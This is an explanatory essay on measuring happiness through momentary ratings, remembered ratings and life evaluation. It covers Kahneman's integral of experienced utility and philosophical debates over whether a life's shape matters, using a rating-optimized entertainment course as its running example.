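# Momentary pleasure, remembered pleasure and life evaluation as targets for optimization

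## Three scores for the same stretch of life

Researchers can measure happiness by asking a person how she feels at this moment, how an episode was after it has ended, or how her life is going. The three scores often differ, even for the same person over the same few weeks, and raising one can leave the others unchanged or lower them. This is a practical problem for anyone who tries to make people happier and measures the result, whether a games studio or the developer of an AI system that learns from its users' ratings.

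Suppose a woman signs up for a four-week entertainment course. For half an hour each evening, she watches comedy, listens to music and plays small games on her phone. Every Monday the material gets stronger, with faster cuts, louder music and bigger prizes. Throughout each session, she uses a slider to rate how she feels from 0 (very bad) through 5 (neither good nor bad) to 10 (very good). Her ratings average 6 in the first week and still 6 in the last. The day after the course ends, the company asks her how the month was overall, and she gives it a 9, with the final evening fresh in her mind. She also rates her life as a whole before and after the course, and gives it a 7 both times.

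She answered honestly every time, but the course made her slightly happier going by the slider, much happier going by her rating of the month, and no happier going by her view of her life.

### Momentary pleasure

Momentary pleasure is how good or bad an experience feels while it is happening. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) names it "instant utility", "utility" being the economist's word for the value of an outcome, and treats it as the basic unit for building up the value of anything that lasts. Adding momentary pleasure up over time gives total experienced pleasure, which the paper calls "total utility" and derives from a formal theory. This total depends on length as well as intensity. The woman on the course spent fourteen hours at one point above neutral; twenty-eight hours at that level would have doubled her total.

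In a laboratory, people can report momentary pleasure continuously. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, viewers moved a sliding knob as their feelings changed during short film clips, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some horrible (an amputation). Where a knob is impractical, researchers can ask for ratings at short intervals. Patients in a Toronto hospital, for example, rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy.

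To measure feelings in daily life, researchers prompt people at random times, on a phone or other device, to answer a few questions about how they feel right then. They call this method experience sampling or ecological momentary assessment. The prompts can also appear inside a video game. For *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play*, Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues (2024) worked with the developer of PowerWash Simulator, a game about cleaning with a pressure washer, to build a version in which a character called "The Researchers" popped up and asked "How are you feeling right now?" Players answered on a slider from "Very bad" to "Very good". The pop-ups came at most six times an hour and at least five minutes apart, and the study collected 162,325 usable answers from 8,695 players.

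Respondents give momentary readings within seconds of the feeling, and the burden on them is mostly the attention this takes. The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, found in *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013) that momentary methods were too burdensome for national surveys, though researchers often regard them as the gold standard. The report lists devices to hand out, people to train and pay, and low response rates, but predicts that smartphones would bring the cost down. Within a decade, momentary datasets had become very large. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) drew on 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults.

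People still ignore some prompts. *Understanding health behaviours in context*, a review of studies that prompted people about habits such as drinking and exercise, reports an average response rate of 81.4% across 348 estimates. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, which covered 626 people in four European countries over nine days, the rate was 63.4% overall and lower at weekends than on weekdays. The missing responses may not be random, and may include moments researchers would especially like to capture. The National Research Council points out that a parent watching a child's first steps or someone fighting with a spouse may well ignore the prompt.

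As a compromise, large surveys often ask about yesterday. Some ask for a summary of the whole day. Others use day reconstruction, in which respondents split the day into episodes and say how each one felt. Both methods rely on memory, but only over a short period. In *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) advises a recall period of 24 hours or less to capture feelings as people experienced them. The companion chapter, *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), warns against using the "yesterday" questions with fewer than 2,000 respondents, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. The questions can therefore describe how a country feels, but they are a poor guide to how one subscriber feels.

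### Remembered pleasure

Remembered pleasure, which Kahneman called "remembered utility", is a person's overall rating of an episode after it has ended. After the clip, the film viewers said how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall. The colonoscopy patients rated their total pain on a 10-point scale and ranked the procedure in a list of unpleasant experiences that included stubbing a toe and an average visit to the dentist. Star ratings for hotels and films are also measures of remembered pleasure, though a hotel guest's rating may reflect the price as well.

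A remembered score takes only one question per episode, but it can be collected only after the episode ends, which is a minute or two for a film clip and a month for the entertainment course. The result therefore depends a lot on where the episode ends, and whoever asks the question partly decides that. The company could have collected twenty-eight remembered scores by asking every evening, or four by asking every Sunday, instead of one for the whole month. Those scores would not necessarily average to the 9 she gave the month.

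A remembered score tends to be close to the average of the most intense moment and the last one, so it can differ from the average of all the moments it covers. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule.

### Life evaluation

Life evaluation is a person's judgment of how their life is going as a whole. The two most common survey questions about it are the Cantril ladder and a question about life satisfaction. The World Happiness Report uses the Cantril ladder for its annual ranking of countries. The respondent imagines a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for her and the bottom is the worst, and says which step she stands on now. The OECD's version of the satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", also answered from 0 to 10. The OECD's notes for interviewers explain that the question is meant to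 get a considered judgment, not the respondent's current emotional state. The mood created by the interview can still affect the answer, so the OECD tells survey designers to put the question near the start and never straight after one about income, discrimination or anything else that might influence the response.

Life evaluation is the easiest of the three scores to collect. The OECD's core set of three questions, which includes one on life satisfaction, takes about a minute. In *Daily time-use compositions of physical behaviours*, a study that draws on New Zealand's official well-being questions, participants answered one life-satisfaction question before the study week began, then each received 21 phone prompts over seven days to record their feelings.

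Life evaluation is also the slowest of the three scores to arrive. The OECD asks statistical offices to collect its core questions at least once a year, and some do so every quarter. The World Happiness Report relies on a poll of about 1,000 people a year in most countries and pools three years of answers to steady the average, so the 2025 figure in Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* (2026) is an average over 2023 to 2025. An app could ask its users the question every night, but each answer would mostly repeat the previous one, with some noise from the mood of the evening. A judgment about life "these days" takes in work, health, money and family, and half an hour of comedy is a small part of that.

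Momentary readings and general judgments of happiness differ even when both take a few seconds on the same phone. In *The reciprocal effects of physical activity and happiness in adolescents*, teenagers moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, and separately picked a face to show how they usually feel. The two answers correlated at 0.30, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

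The PowerWash players reported slightly better moods during play than at the start of a session, by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vuorre and colleagues caution that the game may not be the cause, because someone who has just come home from a stressful job might cheer up anyway. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) matched the Nintendo play records of 703 American adults with a survey. It found no link between hours played over the previous two weeks and either the ladder score or the player's mood when answering, though the sample was too small to rule out a link that matters. Well-being was linked to the players' own opinion of whether gaming helped or hindered the rest of their lives. So a studio that uses its in-game slider and a researcher who uses the ladder could both be right while reporting quite different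 things about the same hobby.

### What people choose, want and like

A company with none of these scores still has sales figures. If the woman pays for a second month, that shows she wanted one. Economists have long treated such choices as evidence of what is good for people, on the theory that a rational person picks whatever will please her most. Kahneman and colleagues call the value inferred from choices "decision utility" and distinguish it from the scores above. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other, even though his experience with one is worse.

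Even people with good memories can choose things that give them little pleasure, because liking and wanting are different processes. Liking is the pleasure something gives, while wanting is the drive to seek it, which can persist when liking fades. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, trace the distinction to experiments on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain's reward regions. The rats never ate or pursued any reward on their own, but they licked their lips as normal rats do when a sweet solution was put in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without showing any more sign of enjoying it. On Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes this system overreact in vulnerable people, so that the sight of the drug triggers increasingly strong wanting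 while liking stays flat or declines. The wanting can even be unconscious. In one study, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose too weak to feel, and pressed it more than the button for salt water, while insisting that both were worthless. How often wanting and liking diverge outside addiction is open to dispute. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that wanting normally follows a thing's reward value, and that the exceptions mostly involve artificial interference with dopamine, as with amphetamine or cocaine. Researchers measure wanting by how hard a person will work for something or, according to *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs*, by asking how much she wants it right now.

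### Adaptation and escalating schedules

Adaptation is the weakening of pleasure or pain from a constant stimulus as a person gets used to it. In *Repeated exposure to odors induces affective habituation of perception and sniffing*, volunteers smelled the same two odors twenty times each, and those who had liked an odor at the start found it less pleasant as the trials went on. Some researchers reserve "adaptation" for changes in the senses and use "habituation" for the brain's declining response to repetition, but the broad meaning covers both. The level of stimulation a person has come to expect is her reference level, and new experiences feel good or bad relative to it. Over much longer periods, the same idea is called the hedonic treadmill: after a rise in income or some other change of fortune, people drift back toward their usual level of well-being. They do not always return to it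 completely, and *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites evidence of lasting changes after unemployment and after marriage.

One obvious answer to adaptation is an escalating schedule, a plan that raises stimulation step by step over time, as the entertainment course does every Monday. *Gradual increases in sugar concentration enhance total perceived sweetness* (Nitto, Ban and colleagues, 2025) tested one that lasts fifteen seconds. A machine fed people a stream of sugar water whose concentration rose from 3.8% to 5.6%, and they rated its sweetness after each of five swallows. They also drank a falling stream and a constant one with the same average concentration. Among people whose sense of sweetness faded on the constant stream, the rising one tasted sweeter in total. The study measured sweetness rather than pleasure, and over fifteen seconds rather than a month.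 Still, its design separates the order of the stimulation from its amount, which the entertainment course does not do because it adds more every week.

### Optimizers and gaming

An optimizer is anything that searches its available actions for the ones that maximize a score, called its target. A sales manager with a quota is an optimizer, and so is software that tries thousands of versions of the Monday program and keeps the ones with the best slider readings.

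Gaming a target means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. For example, a car manufacturer surveys buyers to find out whether the dealer treated them well, and pays a bonus for high marks. When the salesman hands over the keys, he mentions that anything below a ten will count against him. Many buyers give him a ten, so the marks go up while the service stays the same.

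A dealership that treated its customers better would also collect more tens, and a manufacturer that saw only the scores could not tell it from one where the salesman pleaded for them. Scores can also be gamed without anyone intending it. A program that tried many closing lines at random and kept whichever brought in the highest scores could end up with the same plea for a ten that the salesman uses deliberately.

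## The case for adding up pleasure moment by moment

We can't tell whether a higher score is an improvement or a trick unless we know what the score should track. The oldest candidate is pleasure. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism in the late eighteenth century, held that pleasure has two dimensions, intensity and duration. *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) quotes a passage in which he judges an act by adding up all the pleasures and all the pains and seeing which total is greater.

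In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that could measure pleasure. Its needle rises and falls with a person's pleasure and traces a curve on a moving surface. The person's happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line, with any area below the line subtracted. More than a century later, Kahneman and colleagues started from this idea and worked out the assumptions under which the area correctly measures happiness over that period.

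### What choice and memory can miss

By then economists had mostly dropped pleasure from their theories because they thought that nobody could observe it, and that nobody needed to, since choices were evidence enough. The amnesiac with the two toasters is a counterexample to the claim that choices are enough. His choices reveal no difference between the toasters, and if someone asked him at lunch how breakfast had gone, he wouldn't remember the shock. Only someone in the kitchen who saw him gasp and snatch his hand away would know that one breakfast was worse than the other.

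A man with no memory is an extreme case, but Kahneman and colleagues suspect that ordinary people are closer to him than economists assume. In one of their experiments, most people chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials in cold water, apparently because it ended slightly less painfully. They do not conclude that anyone should overrule such choices, because freedom has value and people with the power to coerce may abuse it. They consider these better reasons for leaving people alone than the claim that everyone knows what is good for them.

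Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, objects that the evidence for a general gap between choice and experience is limited. He cites a comparison of British households in which most people's decisions were consistent with maximizing their own reported well-being. That is reassuring about decisions in general, but the toaster argument requires only that a pain can be real even when the person doesn't remember it and their choices don't reflect it.

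### Three axioms and an integral

The formal theory starts from a profile, which gives the level of momentary pleasure at each point in an episode, with zero as the neutral level. Kahneman and colleagues then propose three axioms for ranking profiles from worse to better:

1. Attaching a neutral period to a profile does not change its total.
2. More pleasure at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of a profile with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

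They prove that anyone who accepts all three, along with a technical condition about continuity, must rank profiles by the integral

V = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is momentary pleasure at time t, and v converts a level of pleasure into what a minute at that level is worth. The value of a neutral minute is zero, and v never falls as pleasure rises. Otherwise the three axioms leave its shape open.

The proof divides an hour into at least three equal slices. Since improving one part always improves the whole, the ranking of two ways to fill a slice cannot depend on what fills the others. A theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman then shows that the hour's value can be written as a sum of separate scores, one for each slice. The same pleasure could still score higher in the last slice than in the first, but the axiom about neutral time rules this out. It requires a burst of pleasure to be worth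 the same whether it occurs alone, before neutral time or after it, so its position makes no difference. The same scoring rule therefore applies to every slice, and the sum becomes an integral as the slices get thinner.

The slider in the entertainment course is neutral at 5. On Tuesday evening the woman is at 6 for the whole half hour. On Wednesday evening she is at 5 for twenty minutes and at 9 for the last ten. If every point above neutral counts equally, Tuesday is worth 1 × 30 = 30 point-minutes and Wednesday 4 × 10 = 40, so Wednesday was better. But if a minute at 9 is worth only two minutes at 6, Wednesday is worth only 20 minutes at 6, and Tuesday was better. Both calculations satisfy all three axioms. Wednesday was better only if a minute at 9 is worth more than three minutes at 6.

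A fourth axiom, cardinality, requires that the ranking of two profiles stay the same when both rise by the same number of points for the same length of time, even if the increases come at different times. For example, two evenings might each be 3 points above neutral in the first half and neutral in the second. If the second half of one and the first half of the other each rise by a point, the evenings must still rank equally, so 3 followed by 1 is worth the same as 4 followed by 0. Going from 3 to 4 therefore adds as much as going from 0 to 1. The same argument works for any other step, so v is a straight line and the raw ratings can go directly into the sum.

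This assumes that the distance from 8 to 9 on the slider is the same as the distance from 5 to 6, but people may not use the numbers that way. If they don't, the weaker theorem still holds, and duration can be used to rescale the ratings. In Mitrouchev's example, an observer judges one minute of pain at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3, and can then rescale the ratings so that −5 counts for twice as much as −3.

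Others have reached the same formula from different premises. *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism* starts from a person's preferences among experiences that last for some time and derives an integral of the preference's intensity at each instant. *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025) applies the idea to a whole life and calls it a compelling and commonly held view of lifetime well-being.

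### Order, length and dates

Whatever the shape of v, the total depends only on how much time a person spends at each level of pleasure. Wednesday would be worth the same if the ten minutes at 9 had come first. A month of rising ratings has the same total as a month of the same ratings in reverse, and neither a strong finish nor improvement over a lifetime adds anything extra.

The order of experiences affects how much people enjoy them, which seems at first to be a problem for adding up pleasure moment by moment. Mitrouchev counts it against the theory, using the example of John, who plays football and then has a beer. John rates the game 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he has the beer first, he rates it 5 and then rates the game −3 because he is running on a full stomach, so the total is 2.

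But the swap changed John's ratings, so it changed the pleasures themselves as well as their order. Kahneman and colleagues had anticipated this point. Whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer, and they expect the afternoon's ratings to reflect this. Skyrms and Narens give the same reply about the courses of a meal. A real counterexample would need two pleasures that are rated 6 and 7 whichever comes first, and it is hard to see why their sum should then depend on the order. Kahneman later asked people to imagine a man who had two pleasures just before he died, one much greater than the other, and asked whether it matters which came first if that is all we know. Mitrouchev is unconvinced and would apply the axiom only to episodes far enough apart that neither affects the other. This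 restriction seems unnecessary as long as the ratings capture every effect of earlier events on later feelings.

That condition is hard to meet for an escalating schedule. If the loud music of the third week makes the fourth week duller, the fourth week's ratings must include that loss. If it also makes quiet evenings at home duller, ratings from those evenings must include that loss too, but the company's slider runs only during sessions. The company's total for the course could therefore be accurate for every minute of the sessions and still leave out lost pleasure that the theory counts.

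The total depends on how long an experience lasts, but not on the order of its moments. Adding a pleasant stretch raises the total and adding an unpleasant one lowers it, whereas a pleasant stretch can lower an average. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, defines a person's objective happiness over a period as the average of momentary pleasure, not the sum. Over a fixed period, such as a day, the two measures always rank profiles in the same order. But adding ten more minutes at 6 to Wednesday's session raises the total from 40 to 50 and lowers the average from 1.33 points above neutral to 1.25.

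When a pleasure occurs is also irrelevant to the total. People tend to give less weight to next year than to today when they make choices, and many economists think this can be rational. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the total isn't taken from the standpoint of any particular day, so no day should get extra weight. The difference matters most for habits that are pleasant now and unpleasant later, because discounting the future makes them look better than they are. To support equal weighting, Mitrouchev cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose an agonizing operation on a Tuesday over a much milder one on a Wednesday, and Parfit argued that the day of the week gives him no reason to do so.

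Mitrouchev himself is less sure. He thinks a man might sensibly give less weight to an unpleasant morning than to an evening at home with his cat, because he cares more about the cat. That may be so, but if the man gives the evening extra weight for any reason besides how pleasant it is, he is counting something other than pleasure.

Judgments based on intensity alone differ most from those that also count duration when an outcome mixes pleasure and pain. Suppose a drug gives one hour at 4 points above neutral, followed by ten hours at 1 point below. With raw ratings, the total is 4 − 10 = −6. To break even, the pleasure would have to be ten times as intense as the discomfort. Someone who neglects duration sees a large pleasure and a small pain, and judges the drug worth taking. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that this is part of why some addicts do not regret their addiction, but they offer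 no data on addicts to support it.

### When pleasure is the thing to count

Kahneman and colleagues adopted Bentham's method of adding up pleasure but not the rest of his philosophy. Their theory applies only where someone has already made a separate value judgment that experienced pleasure is a relevant criterion for the outcome. They say such cases don't cover everything people care about, but that the set is "certainly not empty."

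Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, asks what that separate judgment would involve and concludes that the set may be empty, or at least very small. Some of his doubts are about whether pleasure is all that matters. The Vincent van Gogh of legend struggled all his life for no reward, and might still have preferred that life to a happier, unremarkable one. These doubts don't damage the 1997 theory, which already allows that other things matter. Read's other two tests are harder to pass: the measure must capture everything relevant in how a moment feels, and the episode must be independent of the rest of the person's life.

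### Can every moment go on one scale?

The complaint that pleasure can't be meaningfully measured is older than the theory. In 1871 an anonymous reviewer objected that a mathematical science of pleasure would require statements such as that eating a beefsteak is to drinking a glass of beer as five to four, and that these conveyed no meaning to him. Skyrms and Narens reply that duration can give such ratios meaning, as chance does in the standard theory of choice. "Five to four" would mean that four minutes of the steak are worth as much as five minutes of the beer. The scale also has a real zero, since an episode that lasts no time has no value. They admit that this requires some idealized assumptions about psychology, including that a person can rank any two episodes.

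A moment can also be good and bad at once. Mitrouchev mentions eating chocolate while sad, and Read wonders whether colonoscopy patients who rated their pain might also have felt fear, hope or curiosity that the pain scale missed. Kahneman accepted that good and bad feelings seem to come from separate brain systems that can be active together. He maintained that a single value for each moment was still useful, which is a weaker claim than saying it captures the whole feeling.

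The neutral point may be a greater worry, because the whole sum depends on it. Kahneman and colleagues compare it to temperature. If you keep one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, after a while both hands feel the same neutral sensation, even though the temperatures differ. Mitrouchev considers a woman who becomes rich enough for caviar and then rates tuna lower. Her new rating is correct if she enjoys tuna less, but misleading if she enjoys it as much as before and has only become stricter in her ratings. Kahneman thought that in some apparent cases of adaptation, people had likewise only raised their standard for calling themselves satisfied.

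The theory assumes that a person uses the scale consistently, and a small drift can greatly change the total for a long episode. The woman on the course spent fourteen hours at 6. With neutral at 5, that is 14 point-hours of pleasure. If her real neutral point had moved to 5.5, the total would be 7, and if it had moved to 6, the total for the whole month would be zero. The error matters less when comparing two programs of the same length, because with raw ratings it takes the same amount off both.

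A similar question is whether to measure how long a pleasure lasts by the clock or by how long it feels, since an hour in a waiting room can feel much longer than an hour at a party. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, grants that counting felt time seems natural, but argues that no existing account of felt time makes this plausible. That favors using clock time, at least by default.

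None of this lets us add one person's total to another's. In Skyrms and Narens' account, each person's scale has a real zero but an arbitrary unit. In their example, Peter rates two options 5 and 4, and Paul rates them 2 and 3, so each option totals 7. Doubling Peter's numbers makes the first option win, and doubling Paul's instead makes the second win, though neither change affects how anyone feels. A company that adds up its customers' slider readings is therefore assuming that a point represents the same amount of pleasure for each of them.

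### Can one episode stand apart from a life?

Read counts an episode as independent only if it would add the same amount to any life it was part of. A party fails this test, because the invitation cheers the guest up days before and the memory stays with her afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues allowed for some of this by treating, for example, a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and storytelling that follow as a single outcome. Read answers that however far the episode is extended, it will leave out some effects until it includes the person's whole life. He could not think of an episode that was truly independent.

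He is probably right about that, but most decisions require only a comparison. By the third axiom, anything that is the same under both options drops out, so one has to follow only the differences between them. Those differences can continue long after the choice. A colonoscopy that leaves a milder memory may make the patient more willing to have another, and an early diagnosis could matter far more to her lifetime total than an extra minute of discomfort. A sum that covered only the procedure would leave this out, but a sum over her whole life would need readings that nobody has.

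The man with the toasters comes closer than most people to passing Read's test. He does not dread the shock beforehand or remember it the next day, so nearly all of its harm occurs within a few seconds at breakfast, and a measurement of his pleasure at that moment would include it.

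## The case for trusting the remembered experience

Most people remember some of what happens to them, which gives them three reasons to trust their remembered rating of an experience over the sum of its momentary pleasures. A memory can last for decades after the experience ends. People rely on their memories when they decide what to do next. The order of events may also matter in itself, and people can judge that only by looking back over the whole experience.

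### What a person gets to keep

Kahneman (2010), in *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, describes a man who listened to a recording of a symphony. The music was glorious for twenty minutes but ended with a dreadful screech, which the man said had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman disagrees, because the man had already heard the music and the screech ruined only his memory of it. But he also understands why the man felt cheated, since the memory was all he had left of the experience.

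Kahneman estimates that a life contains about 600 million moments of three seconds each, and most are forgotten. But a couple can enjoy remembering a good holiday for forty years. He asks people whether they would still choose the same next vacation if, at the end, they would lose all their pictures and take a drug that erased their memory of it. Anyone who would choose differently wanted the original vacation partly for the memories.

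However, recalling an episode is itself an experience that feels good or bad, so a defender of momentary pleasure can add that feeling to the total. A commenter in *TED Talks*, an online discussion of the lecture, observed that thinking back on good times gives momentary pleasure, just as eating ice cream does. Hersch and Weltman (2025) make the same point about whole lives in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*. Looking back on good times makes life better in those moments, so giving the life extra credit for the memories would count the same benefit twice.

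How much pleasure or pain recall adds depends on how often people remember the event. The woman on the entertainment course got 14 point-hours of pleasure from her sessions. If she later thought about them for one minute a day, at 2 points above neutral, she would need 420 days to get as much pleasure from the memory. Kahneman doubts that people "consume" their memories enough to justify planning vacations around them. But other events have most of their effect afterwards, such as a ten-second humiliation that someone may remember every week for years.

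That is a good reason to keep measuring after an episode ends, but a weaker reason to replace the total with a rating, because we can't tell from the woman's 9 how often she will think about the course or how pleasant those thoughts will be.

### Choosing by memory

Suppose a patient has had two colonoscopies, each by a different surgeon, and must choose one of the surgeons for the next. Kahneman expects the patient to choose the surgeon who left the less painful memory, even if the other caused less pain in total. He thinks people plan the same way, picturing the future as memories they will have.

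Memory matters even to someone who cares only about momentary pleasure. Suppose the company could offer the woman one of two courses. The first averages 7 on the slider, but the last evening goes badly, so she remembers the month as a disappointment and cancels. The second averages 6, and she remembers it fondly and stays for six months. If her evenings would otherwise be neutral, the first course gives her 14 hours × 2 points = 28 point-hours of pleasure, and the second gives her 6 months × 14 hours × 1 point = 84. A company that looked only at the first month's slider readings would pick the first course, even though it gives her a third as much pleasure and leads her to cancel.

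A plan for someone's evenings is also flawed if the company behind it has to keep telling her that she is having a better time than she remembers. She might change her mind if the company showed her the readings of her pleasure at the time. But if she still looked back on the evenings with distaste, she would have little reason to let anyone keep arranging them for her benefit.

But this shows only that memory influences choices, not that it accurately measures how good an experience was. Kahneman calls this influence a tyranny, in which people put themselves through experiences they don't need for the sake of the story afterwards. Price, habit and advertising also affect whether the woman renews, and nobody treats them as measures of how good her month was. The argument from choice does rule out plans that leave people with memories they can't accept, but among the remaining plans, the one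 that produces the best memories may not be the best plan.

### Velleman's two lives

The third argument would hold even if nobody enjoyed looking back. *Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and early setbacks, and then leads to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters in midlife and misery in old age. Suppose every moment in one life has an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the improving life better to live, and not just better to read about.

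*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) quotes a numerical example of a similar pair of lives from the philosopher Larry Temkin. Each life has five stretches of twenty years. One rises through levels of well-being of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the other falls through the same levels, so both add up to 250. If the declining life had ended at 12 instead of 10, its sum would be 252, and anyone who simply added up the stretches would have to call it the better life.

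Velleman claims only that a person could reasonably think an improving life is better, which is enough for his argument because adding up moments rules this out from the start. He also finds the additive view odd when applied to a biography. On that view, each happy year of childhood raises the lowest value the life could end up with, and each unhappy year lowers the highest. But readers who finish the early chapters don't think the subject has already secured fifteen years' worth of good life. Some people may find the additive view less odd, since later misery can't take away the benefit of a happy childhood.

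The philosopher Michael Slote explains the preference by arguing that good things count for more when they come late in life. Velleman disagrees. A politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and told nothing else, would probably be indifferent. He would start to care if he learned that the later decade would follow a long struggle to succeed, or that the earlier one would come just before his career declined.

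In Velleman's view, the value of a life depends on the meaning that its events give each other. If a politician struggles for years and then wins an election, the victory rewards his efforts. If he wins the lottery instead and retires young, his struggles turn out to have been unnecessary, even if he is just as happy from then on. Likewise, ten troubled years of marriage may be wasted if they end in divorce and a happy second marriage, but they can be the foundation of later happiness if the couple work through their troubles together.

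### Why the parts can't be valued separately

This conflicts with the axiom of Kahneman and colleagues that replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total always improves the whole. Suppose the lottery winner's retirement is slightly more pleasant than the elected politician's years in office. If their earlier struggles were identical, the axiom implies that the lottery winner has the better life. Velleman can say that the politician's life is better because only the election rewards the struggle. If both men had had an easy youth, with no struggle to reward, Velleman could prefer the lottery winner's life. The ranking of the two endings then depends on the beginning, so the value of a life can't be a sum of separate scores for its parts.

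Giving extra weight to later years, or to improvement, would not solve this problem, because the elected politician and the lottery winner could have the same level of well-being at every age.

Velleman compares moments to food. A second egg roll is usually worth less than the first, and an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the two separately. When we judge how well someone is doing at one moment, we leave out how that moment interacts with earlier and later events, so adding up these judgments also omits those interactions.

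Kahneman and colleagues could accept much of this, since their total covers only pleasure. Velleman thinks a person has one interest in doing well now and another in having a good life, and that neither automatically overrides the other. He suggests that a cow has only the first, because it can't think about its life as a whole.

### Hope, pride and bias

The philosopher Fred Feldman defends hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it. Hersch and Weltman describe his reply to cases like these. If people notice that their lives are improving, they get extra pleasure from it, such as hope or pride, so the two lives did not contain equal pleasure. If they don't notice, it is hard to see how the improvement benefited them.

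Velleman anticipated the suggestion that people who prefer an improving life tacitly assume it contains more good moments. He doubts this, because they would probably explain their preference just by saying that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. Dorsey tries to rule out the extra pleasure by stipulation. He compares O. J. Simpson, the football star whose fame ended in a murder trial and later prison, with an invented J. O. Nospmis, who goes from prison for armed robbery to a celebrated career as a basketball coach. Dorsey believes Nospmis's life has something good that Simpson's lacks, even if Simpson never minded having once been better off. This should persuade only readers who can ignore pride and disappointment when they compare the two lives, and it is not clear that many can.

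Hersch and Weltman explain the preference for improvement differently. They imagine two versions of Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who ages backwards. One lives in the normal order and gets 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 units of well-being in successive stages. The other gets the same amounts in reverse, so both total 52. Once their lives are under way, the first man always has more to look forward to, and more of his worst years are behind him. It makes sense to want to be in his position at any given age, but that preference is about what is still to come and gives no reason to rank one completed life above the other.

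They also imagine a genie who offers a happy person the chance to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness. It would be strange to refuse in order to keep an upward slope. Fletcher's *All's Well That Ends Well?* gives a similar example, in which a successful man who has forgotten the first half of his life hires someone to investigate it. The investigator calls with the "good news" that his early life was horrible, so his life took an uphill shape. Fletcher also considers people who leave parties early and read slightly less enjoyable books while they are young, so that their later years will be an improvement. If an upward slope were good in itself, they would have at least some reason to do this, and he thinks they have none.

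These examples are convincing against the view that slope matters, but less convincing against Velleman, because boredom and misery that lead to nothing don't redeem anything. Fletcher's case of children whose conditions limit them to very short lives is harder for Velleman to answer. It seems better for such a life to improve than to decline, even though the child is too young for a story of struggle and reward.

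Fletcher concludes that how people fare at the very end of life counts for more than how they fare at other times. He suspects this period may be as short as a person's last hours. If you had one dose of painkiller and two strangers were in equal pain, one dying and the other in midlife, he thinks you would have some extra reason to give it to the dying one. On this view, nobody has a reason to spoil their youth, because making the beginning worse doesn't make the end better.

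Even people who value a good ending must consider what they might give up for it. Cahn and Vitrano, in *The Trajectory of a Life* (2025), warn that decades of hardship may never lead to success. Even if success comes, they doubt that such a life will bring more satisfaction than one that was mostly happy but ended in frustration.

### What a quick rating leaves out

A politician can't know on election night whether he has begun a long career or had his last success. Later events won't change how good the evening felt, but on Velleman's view they can change what it contributed to his life. Similarly, the woman who rates her month the day after it ends can't yet tell whether the course has given her a lasting love of jazz or made quiet evenings seem dull.

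If the case for memory rests on what lasts, what people later choose and what events turn out to mean, it supports relying on an informed judgment more than on a quick rating. Someone who recorded her momentary pleasure with a slider could make such a judgment a few months later, after looking at the readings and thinking about how she had spent her evenings since. Similarly, a man who enjoyed the first twenty minutes of a symphony before hearing a screech might still say, when reminded of that enjoyment, that the screech ruined the experience. That answer would deserve more weight than the same remark made immediately after the screech.

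### A schedule that ends at its height

The entertainment course saved its strongest material for the end and got a 9. If the memory stays pleasant and she returns to it often, this is a real benefit. She may also be more likely to pay for a second month, but the company would then have to start that month at the level of the fourth week or risk disappointing her.

The order of events adds little to the case for trusting the remembered experience. The woman's average slider rating was no higher in the last week than in the first, so someone who values improvement for its own sake would find none.

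Fletcher quotes Dorsey's example of a person connected for life to a machine that increases his pleasure twice a year. A second person's machine starts high and decreases his pleasure at the same rate, so the two lives contain equal total pleasure. Dorsey thinks the order of events can matter, but not here, because these lives contain only bare sensation. He thinks an upward slope is only a sign that the events of a life are related in valuable ways. Fletcher is less willing to dismiss the order, especially if one of the lives ends in pain. But his argument is about the end of a life, and he doesn't think it has to apply to the end of each part, just as a novel's last page can matter more than the last page of each chapter.

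Four weeks of piano lessons ending in a recital could produce the same slider readings as the entertainment course. The recital would give the dull scales of the first week a purpose, because she would have needed them to play well. The finale of the entertainment course is closer to winning the lottery, since the company turned up the music and she only had to watch. That finale is also the high point of only one month, and it may begin a decline if ordinary evenings bore her afterwards.

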